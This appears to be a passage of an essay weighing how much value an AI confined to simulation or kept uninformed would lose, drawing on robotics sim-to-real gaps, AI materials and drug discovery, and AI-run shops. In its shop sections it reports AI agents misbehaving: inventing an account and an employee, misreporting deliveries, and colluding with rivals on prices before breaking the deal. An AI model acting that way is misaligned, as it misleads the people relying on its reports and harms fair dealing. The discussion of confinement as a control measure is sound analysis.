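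Some results in computer science look more practical. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, called matrices, in roughly n^(9/4) steps. The method taught in school takes about n³. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so this sounds extremely valuable. If n doubles, the school method takes 8 times as long and the new method only about 4.8 times as long. However, the exponent shows only how the time grows, not how long the method takes to begin with. If the new method needed a trillion times as many operations at the start, it would overtake the school method only when

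n³ = 10¹² × n^(9/4), which gives n = 10¹⁶

No computer could store a matrix with a trillion rows. That figure is invented, but earlier record-breaking methods of this type have been useless in practice for the same reason.

OpenAI's models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time to solve certain logical puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Faster algorithms for scheduling or biology might eventually follow, but 杨 notes that finding practical ones will take much more research.

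AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule has the clearest economic value of any result here, though few mathematicians would find it impressive. A 0.7% saving is worth about $70 million for every $10 billion a company has invested in computers. The rule is valuable because Google already owned the machines and knew exactly what it was wasting.

Mathematics can take a very long time to become profitable. Number theory had almost no commercial use until the 1970s, when cryptographers began to build codes on it that later protected much of the trade on the internet. Some of the 2026 theorems may be just as useful eventually. But a company that confined its AI to mathematics would have to pay for the computing power now and need another source of income while it waited.

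## Do results found in simulation hold for medicines, materials and machines?

Medicines, materials and machines have obvious buyers, unlike most theorems, but no program can check a drug the way Lean checks a proof. People find out whether a simulated result holds by testing it in the real world. The simulation gap is how much worse it performs there than in the simulation.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that are easy to run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, such as a floor with too little friction. The performance gap is the difference in how well a given policy does in the two worlds, a policy being the program that decides what a robot does next. They define it as

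G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where π is the policy and J is its average score in each world. The simulation gap is the same quantity without the bars, so it is positive when the simulation flatters the robot. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 60% of the time in reality has a simulation gap of 20 points.

A robot trained in a very inaccurate simulator can still perform almost as well in the real world. For example, if the simulator gets the colour of every object wrong, the error doesn't affect a robot that ignores colour. Aljalbout and colleagues say that nobody can copy the real world exactly, but that a policy can still transfer if it is robust to the differences.

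### Where the gap comes from

Every simulator leaves out some physics. Most treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, though real robot arms bend under load. Few model the battery. When a real robot accelerates hard, its battery voltage drops and the motors deliver less force than in the simulation.

A simulator can also use the right law with the wrong number. Friction, for example, is hard to measure and changes as parts wear.

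Training makes a simulator's errors more harmful, because a policy can score well by exploiting them. Suppose a simulated foot can sink slightly into the floor, and the program corrects this by pushing it out too hard. Training that rewards speed may produce a way of running that uses the extra push to bounce, though the same error might have been harmless for a robot that walked normally.

A simulation's scoring rule can be wrong even when its physics is accurate. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that inserts a part to the correct depth and receives credit, although the part wouldn't hold in a real fixture.

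*Physical AI* adds that any of these gaps grows when each action depends on the result of the last. Suppose a robot must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time in simulation, it will complete about 95% of its attempts. If its success rate per step falls to 99% in reality, it will complete only about 60%.

### The best of 10,000

Exploiting errors doesn't require a learning robot. It happens whenever people pick the highest score from a long list.

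Suppose that 10,000 candidate alloys all have exactly the same real strength, 50 on some scale. A simulator scores each one with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 10,000 such errors is on average about 3.85 standard deviations, so the expected top score is

50 + 3.85 × 10 = 88.5

The engineers who make the top-scoring alloy will get a strength of 50. If they use more computing power to search a million candidates instead, the top score rises to about 99 but the alloy is no stronger, so the score overstates its strength by more.

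Scoring the winner again with a new random error would expose the problem, since its second score would average 50. But most errors in a simulator repeat. If a simulator leaves out some of the physics, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and another simulator based on the same textbook may give the same answer.

Simulated screening is still very useful when some candidates really are better. If 10 of the 10,000 alloys in the example had a real strength of 80, about 5 of them would score above 80, along with about 13 of the 9,990 ordinary ones. Most of the shortlist would be ordinary alloys, but engineers who tested it in random order could expect to find a strong one after three or four tests, compared with about 900 without the simulator.

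So a confined AI could spare people most of the experiments they would otherwise run, even if most of its suggestions were wrong. The evidence from robots, materials and medicines is mostly consistent with this, though the consequences of a failed suggestion differ greatly between these fields.

### The same robot in both worlds

Robots provide the cleanest measurements of the gap between simulation and reality, because researchers can run the same policy in simulation and on hardware. Hickok (2026) did this in *SO-101 Bench* with a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. He built a digital twin, a detailed simulated copy of the arm and its surroundings. People operated the simulated arm by remote control to record 3,629 demonstrations, which Hickok used to train several policies. The tasks were to put household objects in a bin, place them next to or between other objects, or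 move them in a given direction.

Hickok then ran five systems on 45 arrangements of objects, both in the twin and on a real table in a room that hadn't appeared in training. Four were policies trained only on the simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code to move the arm, and one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, did the grasping.

| System | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Gap in percentage points |
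|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The simulation ranked all five systems correctly but overstated how good each one was. Someone could have relied on it to choose between them, but not to decide whether any was ready for a factory.

Much of the trouble arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place, which counted as a failure. GR00T put a single object in the simulated bin nine times out of nine, but in the real one only three times out of nine. The simulated bin's weight would have been easy to correct. It was harder to know that the weight mattered, which Hickok learned by using the real arm.

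His training did include a standard defence against the gap, domain randomisation. Instead of one simulated world, the designers use many that differ at random, and choose the policy that does best on average across them:

maximise E[J_ξ(π)]

Here ξ stands for the settings of one simulated world, such as its lighting or friction. The real world should then look to the robot like one more variation.

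To stop a cup weighing 3 newtons from slipping, a robot holding it between two fingers must press with each finger with a force of at least 3/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. If μ is always 0.5 in training, the robot can hold the cup with 3 newtons, but it will then drop a real cup for which μ is 0.4. If μ varies between 0.3 and 0.7 in training, and dropping the cup is worse than squeezing it, the robot does best to press with 5 newtons, which is enough to hold the real cup. This heavier grip might crush a paper cup, though, and it would be too weak if the real value were 0.2. The designers need some knowledge of the real world to choose the range, so the information limit on a confined AI still applies.

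Hickok randomised the lighting, cameras, backgrounds and robot colours, all of which affect what the robot sees. This probably helped the policies work in an unfamiliar room, but it couldn't prepare them for a bin that looked right and weighed too little.

Five systems and 45 arrangements are not many, and a correct ranking in one simulator is weak evidence about others. *PolaRiS* (2025) found a poor correlation between the simulated and real performance of leading general-purpose robot policies, then improved it by adding some simulated data to their training. Policies can also perform better in reality than in simulation. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy called π0 stacked dishes in every real attempt but in only 34% of simulated ones. A policy trained mostly on real camera images may do worse in simulation because simulated images are unfamiliar to it.

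Simulators can also reveal dangers. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google's researchers searched for unsafe behaviour in a simulator that generates video, then reproduced examples of it with real robots. When a simulator is used for testing, such warnings may be more valuable than an accurate estimate of how often a robot succeeds.

A failed attempt with a small robot arm takes a few minutes and might break a mug, so people can correct much of the mismatch between simulation and reality by alternating between simulated and real trials. Materials take longer to test, and it can be hard to tell whether a test has succeeded.

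### New materials that were not new

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, an AI system that had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. It classed about 381,000 of them as stable, meaning that the compound can't lower its energy by separating into other known compounds. GNoME's neural networks proposed structures and estimated their energies. Researchers then checked the promising ones with conventional quantum-mechanical calculations and trained the networks on the results. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

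At the same time, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. Software planned the recipes and interpreted the X-ray patterns. The researchers reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted, all supposedly new.

Chemists soon disputed the novelty of both sets of results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many of the predicted compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes them unpromising as products even if their predicted energies are right. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which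 the atoms are disordered.

Disorder is a good example of missing physics. The calculations assume that each element sits neatly on its own sites in the crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, a material settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS

where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy, which is higher when the atoms are mixed up. Suppose that keeping two elements apart lowers the energy by 0.03 electronvolts per site. At absolute zero the neat arrangement wins. At 1,000 kelvin, randomly mixing equal amounts of the two elements lowers the free energy by kT ln 2, or about 0.06 electronvolts per site (k is Boltzmann's constant), so the disordered arrangement wins. The chemist who wanted a new ordered compound gets a disordered one that may have been in the literature for decades.

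The A-Lab's mistakes came from software that misread the evidence, not from a lack of real experiments, and it took experienced crystallographers to notice them. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have similar X-ray patterns, so an automatic test that accepts a rough match will count both as successes. This is the same kind of error as crediting a robot for a part that wouldn't hold.

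A later case was similar. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers presented MatterGen, which generates crystal structures with properties the user requests. They asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and collaborators made one of the candidates, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured resistance was 169 gigapascals, fairly close to the target. But the materials scientist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that chemists had reported the compound in its disordered form in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

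MatterGen's prediction was still useful, because someone who needs a stiff material may not care whether it is new. The criticism weakens claims about how much these systems discover more than it weakens their calculations. GNoME's energies may be accurate for most of its structures, but a list of 381,000 stable compounds doesn't show which ones somebody can make or what they would be useful for.

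Some of those who made the predictions have since turned to laboratory experiments. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead GNoME, co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025 to combine AI with automated experiments. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain. They presumably think that more experiments would now be more useful to them than another million predictions.

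### A drug that has reached its final trials

Medicine has the longest delay between a promising design and a reliable answer about whether it works. AI can help choose a target in the body and design a molecule, but nobody has anything like Armstrong's simulated patient, so people have to take the drug to find out.

The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took roughly 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing a candidate for further development. The company also needed animal studies and a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers before it could give the drug to patients.

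*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial of the drug in patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the drug. The trial mainly tested safety. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common treatment-related reasons for stopping.

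The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. At the highest dose this rose by an average of 98 millilitres (95% confidence interval 11 to 186), while in the placebo group it fell by 20 millilitres (−116 to 76). The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to a patient whose lungs are getting worse. But the two groups had only 18 and 17 people. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference anywhere between slightly below zero and about 245 millilitres, so the result is encouraging but doesn't rule out that the drug has no effect.

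AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", and the researchers asked for longer trials in more varied patients. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a phase III trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval.

Success rates across many drugs show more clearly which part of the work AI has improved. The usual source for these rates is a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis. *Redefining drug discovery* reports its finding that 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules succeeded in phase I, and ProMarket explains that success in phase II fell back to the industry's ordinary rate. Roland (2026) gives more recent figures in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, comparing AI-enabled programmes at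 small companies with other programmes at similar companies.

| Stage | What people mainly learn | AI-designed drugs | Drugs in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Whether people tolerate the molecule, and how the body handles it | 80–90% in the 2024 analysis, 75% in IQVIA's | 40–65% |
| Phase II | Whether it seems to help patients | About 40% in the 2024 analysis, on par with other drugs in IQVIA's | 29–40%, depending on who counts |
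| Phase III | Whether it works in a large trial | Too few to say | Not compared |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether it is toxic and how long it stays in the blood. Chemists have measured these properties for many molecules, so an AI has plenty of data to learn from. Phase II tests an idea about the disease. If blocking a certain protein doesn't slow lung scarring, even the best molecule for blocking it will fail.

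Part of the phase I advantage may come from choosing safer projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The samples are also tiny. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* puts the phase II success rate at 40%, compared with an industry average of 29%, but only ten trials had been completed. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

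Better molecules would still help, even without a better understanding of disease. Of 100 ordinary drugs that enter phase I, about 50 pass. If 40% of those pass phase II, 20 reach the final stage. If 85 of 100 AI-designed drugs pass phase I and 40% of those pass phase II, 34 reach the final stage, which is 70% more.

As of October 2026, the US regulator, the FDA, had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Several such drugs have failed. One was an ALS drug from Verge Genomics that never got beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

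Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists it for an FDA decision in early 2027. Its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so it may become the best example of a simulated result that holds in patients. But it is an easier case than rentosertib, because it acts on a protein called TYK2, and the FDA approved another company's drug against that protein in 2022. Doctors therefore had good reason to expect a well-designed molecule would help.

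A company would have to run the same trials whether a confined or a free AI designed the molecule, so none of these failures shows that the confined AI would do worse. Confinement adds a loss only if the AI can't get the experimental results, or gets them later than a free AI would.

### A model with a laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment that gives some idea of how useful quick access to results is. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein using material extracted from cells instead of living cells. The yield depends on the concentrations of many interacting ingredients, and no simulator can predict it reliably.

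GPT-5 chose a set of mixtures, robots prepared them, and instruments measured how much protein each one made. The model then used the measurements to choose the next set. In six rounds it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein to about 40% below the previous best. People still had to prepare and load the materials.

GPT-5 was trained on a great deal of biochemistry, so its first mixtures already reflected much of what chemists had written. It still needed several rounds to beat the record. The improvement after the first round came from reasoning about facts that no one had recorded until the robots measured them.

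The A-Lab also had robots and a cycle of experiments, but Ginkgo's question was much easier to answer because the test protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much of it there is. As in mathematics, the advantage of a real laboratory depends heavily on being able to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Ginkgo's result also concerns only one protein, and a mixture that suits it may not suit another.

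GPT-5 was acting on the real world here, though only by choosing what went into thousands of tiny wells. People who wanted to confine it could have kept most of the benefit by approving a list of harmless ingredients at the start and reviewing the plan before each round. Six reviews would not have delayed the project much. This approach is similar to the earlier proposal to halt a simulation whenever an experiment is needed, but it involves hardly any simulation.

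### Could a smarter AI do without the experiments?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that would hold back a very intelligent AI: the outside world moves at its own speed, necessary data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, people and their institutions impose constraints, and physical laws can't be broken.

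The list explains the differences between the three fields fairly well. Hickok's robots lacked one piece of data, the weight of a bin, but most tests took a few minutes or less and needed nobody's permission. Disorder in crystals is a problem of complexity, and a furnace test takes hours or days. A lung drug faces almost all of the limits at once. The disease progresses slowly, biologists lack data on what drives it, the body is too complicated to calculate, and regulators rightly want volunteers to be safe. Physical law matters least to the comparison because it limits a free AI and a confined one equally.

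Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But he has in mind an AI that analyses data, designs experiments and runs them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. His forecast is for an AI with an output channel and a steady supply of experimental results, so it doesn't support the idea that an AI could achieve the same inside a simulation.

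One objection is that all this evidence comes from systems far less capable than those confinement is meant for. A much more intelligent AI might learn from one experiment what people learn from a hundred. Amodei partly agrees, as he expects AI to use its intelligence to find more and more ways around the other limits over time. Some of his critics think he is too cautious and that AI could quickly remove most of the delays, for example by building robots that do laboratory work far faster than people.

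A more intelligent AI would be harder to fool with high scores. With the 10,000 identical alloys, it might work out that the simulator's scores were only noise and predict a strength of 50 for every alloy, so the engineers wouldn't be disappointed. In the version with ten strong alloys, it would know that an alloy scoring just over 80 was probably ordinary, but it still couldn't tell which ones were strong without more information about the alloys.

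The objection also has opposite consequences for confinement, depending on whether the AI needs fewer experiments or runs them faster. Suppose a problem takes 20 rounds of experiments. An unconfined AI with its own laboratory completes a round in one day, while a confined AI waits six more days for people to review each round. The unconfined AI finishes in 20 days and the confined one in 140. If both become clever enough to need only 4 rounds, they finish in 4 days and 28 days, so confinement adds 24 days instead of 120. But if the unconfined AI instead builds a laboratory that completes a round in an hour, it finishes all 20 rounds in less than a day. The confined AI could design the same laboratory for people to build, but the reviews would still take 120 days.

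Six days of review make almost no difference to a drug that needs a three-year trial. The critics would have to show that AI can shorten the trial itself, perhaps by using a few weeks of measurements to predict patients' outcomes over several years. Phase II success rates could provide good early evidence. If AI-designed drugs began to succeed in 80% of phase II trials rather than 40%, and not just against familiar targets, it would suggest that AI could predict a drug's effect on a disease before anyone tried it.

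## How much of the economic benefit depends on real people and markets?

A drug that passes every trial still earns nothing until somebody manufactures it, delivers it to pharmacies and persuades doctors to prescribe it. A confined AI can't do any of this itself. An uninformed AI is worse off, because it doesn't know what pharmacies are or what people want from them.

A confined AI's lack of knowledge about the real world is harder to make up for than its inability to act there. People can carry out its instructions, but those instructions are useful only if the AI knows what customers want.

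### Designing a processor without knowing the world

In 2022 two contributors to an online forum argued about how much less useful an AI becomes when its makers keep it uninformed. One of them, who was sceptical of the idea, imagined two teams. Team A's AI understands human beings, their languages, their technology and their economy. Team B's AI knows nothing about these, so there are many tasks that only Team A's AI can do. The sceptic thought Team B's AI was probably so useless that people could ignore it, except perhaps as a test bed for ways of making AI safe. It might help with proofs, but the sceptic didn't expect proofs to change the world much. The sceptic wrote this before the proofs of 2026, which were produced by informed AIs.

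The other contributor thought that science and engineering need little knowledge of people. A program that plays the board game Go is safe however well it plays, and the same might be true of an AI that develops technology. They would keep the AI away from politics and social life but might let it learn about the human economy.

The sceptic replied that this abandoned the plan they were discussing. Under that plan, the AI would see only data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like creatures had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate picture of the atom. The chemical industry would look different in that universe, and so would the clothing industry if everyone lived under water. An AI therefore can't learn about the human economy without learning a good deal about humans.

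The sceptic's example of useful technical work was designing a faster computer processor. Breaking the job into steps shows where an uninformed AI would get stuck.

| Step | What the AI has to know about the real world | Could an uninformed AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the processor should be good at | Which programs customers run, and what they would pay for speed or battery life | No |
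| Design circuits for arithmetic | Almost nothing, since the logic is the same everywhere | Yes |
| Place the components so that the wires are short | A list of components and connections | Yes |
| Keep existing software running | How programmers' tools work, with samples of real code | Only if people supply them |
| Fit the design to a factory | What current machines can make, and from which materials | Only if people supply the details |
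| Buy land, negotiate with suppliers and get permits | Prices, laws and the people involved | No |

The choice of what to build depends on what buyers want as well as on physics. Suppose one design is 20% faster than another but uses twice as much power. A phone maker would reject the faster design, while a firm that trades shares at high speed might pay extra for it. The sceptic expected people to settle such trade-offs by discussing them with the AI in English, but Team B's AI doesn't speak English.

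An informed AI in the same confinement could attempt every step except the last, and could draft the letters and permit applications for people to send. For a processor, then, the AI's ignorance reduces the benefit more than its inability to act does.

Designers can make an uninformed AI more useful by turning facts about the world into rules. They could tell it that no two lines in a drawing may be closer than a certain distance, without telling it that the lines are wires or that a factory can't print them any closer. Much engineering can be expressed this way. But somebody has to write the rules, and the AI can learn something about its makers' technology from each one, so with enough rules it is no longer uninformed.

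The sceptic concluded that only "a few extremely narrow slices" of the work would be the same in a universe with different physics, so nobody could claim that Team B is at no disadvantage. The other contributor accepted that this might be a big concern but still wanted to measure how much a confined AI could do. That is reasonable, because the exchange established that there is a disadvantage but not its size. Developers could train two models in the same way, except with everything about people and commerce removed from one model's data, and give both the same engineering tasks with written specifications. The result would be easy to predict for buying land but much harder to predict for designing a pump.

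### Research or ordinary work?

How much economic benefit a confined AI loses by being unable to perform services depends on how much of AI's value would come from services. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

Erdil and Barnett's evidence comes from 1988 to 2022, when output per American worker rose by about 1.9% a year. By official estimates, private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, for a total of 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing techniques.

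Erdil and Barnett also compare the elasticities of labour and R&D, meaning the percentage by which output rises when each input rises by 1%. They put labour's at about 0.6, roughly five times that of R&D. If AI added the equivalent of 10% to all labour, output would rise by 1.1^0.6 − 1, or about 6%. Adding 10% to R&D alone would raise it by about 1%. In some influential economic models, R&D drives all productivity growth and has an elasticity of 0.3, but even then output would rise by only about 3%.

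Suppose a free AI's benefits were split like past growth, with 20% from research and 80% from everything else. If confinement preserved half of the research benefits and a tenth of the rest, the retained share would be 10% + 8% = 18%, less than half the figure in the first example of the formula.

However, Erdil and Barnett's own figures show that research is a very good use of a limited number of AI workers. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Adding 10% to all labour therefore costs about 20 times as much as adding 10% to research labour, but produces only about five times the gain. An extra worker is thus worth roughly four times as much in research as in the economy as a whole, though four is probably too high because some of the gain from R&D comes from its equipment. So confining AI to research would give up most of the total benefit but keep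 some of the most valuable uses. Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI used only to automate R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

A confined AI couldn't automate all of R&D, though. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's job and judged that six need only abstract reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks, which include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely.

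The best reply to Erdil and Barnett that bears on confinement is *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum post that generally praises their article. The post predicts that companies will automate AI research before most other office work. AI researchers earn high salaries, so even an expensive AI could be worth using in their place. Research also tolerates mistakes, since one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, and it faces few regulations. The post also argues that Erdil and Barnett overlook research into computer chips, which could reinforce progress in software.

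AI research happens mostly on computers, so it should survive confinement better than medicine or retail. But Erdil and Barnett doubt that it can run far ahead of the rest of the economy, because researchers need computing power for experiments. They point to American manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 each input limits what the other can achieve. If researchers and computing power started out equally important and combined in the same way, then even an unlimited supply of researchers with fixed computing power would raise research output by a factor of only

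(1/2)^(−0.7/0.3) ≈ 5

Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI research, and at 1 or above there would be no such ceiling.

Another objection, from a commenter on the forum post, is that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than it adds to the economy. This seems right, since a cheap pill that replaced months of hospital treatment could even reduce measured spending. Anyone who values health much more than other goods should give discoveries more weight in the retained share than Erdil and Barnett's figures suggest.

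### Services that pass through a person

A confined AI could still provide services that consist of a document. Suppose a translator needs an hour to translate a contract but only five minutes to check an AI's translation. With a confined AI, that translator could deliver 12 contracts an hour instead of one. An unconfined AI could deliver thousands, but a twelvefold gain is still very large. Human checking works much less well for calming an angry customer on the telephone, because each sentence depends on the customer's last reply and the customer would hang up during a five-minute check.

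The economists Jones and Tonetti study "weak links", tasks that hold back output when everything around them speeds up. In their model, automation makes growth accelerate, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration, because the tasks people still do slowly limit the gains from automating the rest. Confinement would make checking the AI's output a weak link in every industry. But many industries would have other weak links anyway, such as slow drug trials, so the extra loss from confinement would be smaller there.

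### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a small shop takes both knowledge of customers and action in the world. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, has had AI models do this in simulation and in reality. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave nine language models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. Soon afterwards, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month or so.

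| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, with five runs each | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic's staff, who could send it messages |
| Suppliers | Emails written by another model, using facts about real wholesalers | Andon Labs, posing as a wholesaler |
| Restocking | A second program | Andon Labs' staff, at an hourly rate |
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages, or 222 simulated days at most | About a month |

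The formula for customers works roughly as follows. For each product, a language model chooses the normal daily sales, a reference price p₀ and a price elasticity e. At price p,

sales = normal sales × (1 + e × (p − p₀)/p₀)

The program then adjusts the result for the weather, the day, the season and the range of products, and adds random variation. If a machine normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and e is −1.5, raising the price to $2.40 cuts sales to 7 a day.

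Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who tried the same task for five hours ended with $844. But the model was unreliable. In one run it treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

The real shop lost money, even though it used a newer model. Some failures of its AI shopkeeper, which Anthropic called Claudius, resembled those in the simulation. For example, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist and claimed to have discussed restocking with an imaginary employee of Andon Labs.

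Other failures depended on real customers. Simulated customers could respond to a price only by buying more or less, but Anthropic's staff could also argue with Claudius. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and one of them started a trend for tungsten cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. It offered staff a 25% discount although they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a refrigerator where staff could get the same drink free.

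All of these situations could be simulated. A programmer could easily add a free refrigerator to Vending-Bench, for example, but would have to think of it first.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the project's second phase, newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks by December. The business had also expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and was instructed to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds.

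People still found new ways to cause trouble. A staff member proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree until someone told them about a 1958 US law banning trade in onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that "simulations (like Andon Labs' Vending-Bench evaluation) only get you so far".

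### The latest results

Andon Labs has since used its experience with real shops to make its simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a version in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it. The $63,000 estimate assumes no such rivals, so the gap between it and $11,182 overstates how far the models are from a good human player.

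The real vending machine in Anthropic's office seems to be doing well. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better. He gave no profit figure, and the business is small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 across the company's seven machines.

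Larger businesses have done worse. In April 2026 an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, opened a shop in San Francisco with $100,000. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), $60,000 was left five months later, and the shop's sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 in its first weeks. Some of that spending went on setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days the AI's computing costs matched or exceeded its sales.

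In December, Andon Labs published a test in which models chose their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with no sales and an average loss of $89. A model that spent nothing would have done better. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. Few human founders would make a profit within 77 hours either, especially under rules that forbade contacting strangers.

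The difference between the simulated profits and the real losses can't be attributed to simulation alone, because the shops don't match each other as Hickok's simulated and real tables did. They use different models, sell different things and have different costs. The original Vending-Bench score, for instance, leaves out the cost of running the model. Project Vend's improvement is also hard to interpret, because the models and tools changed at the same time and the staff grew tired of asking for discounts.

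The results suggest that confining AIs would currently lose little of the benefit from AI-run shops, because unconfined AIs are mostly bad at running them. This may change. Petersson expects AI to be able, in about two years, to replace the people who run something like Walmart, and in about five, to do the same in health care.

### Does skill need real practice?

An AI might have to work in the real world to become good at this kind of job. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs only the real world supplies the problems to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in an isolated data centre to get better at its tests than at the work they represent.

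For most tasks, he says, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps of the task itself. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Computer code is an exception, because the text is the finished work. Learning more efficiently from each example wouldn't help where there are no relevant examples.

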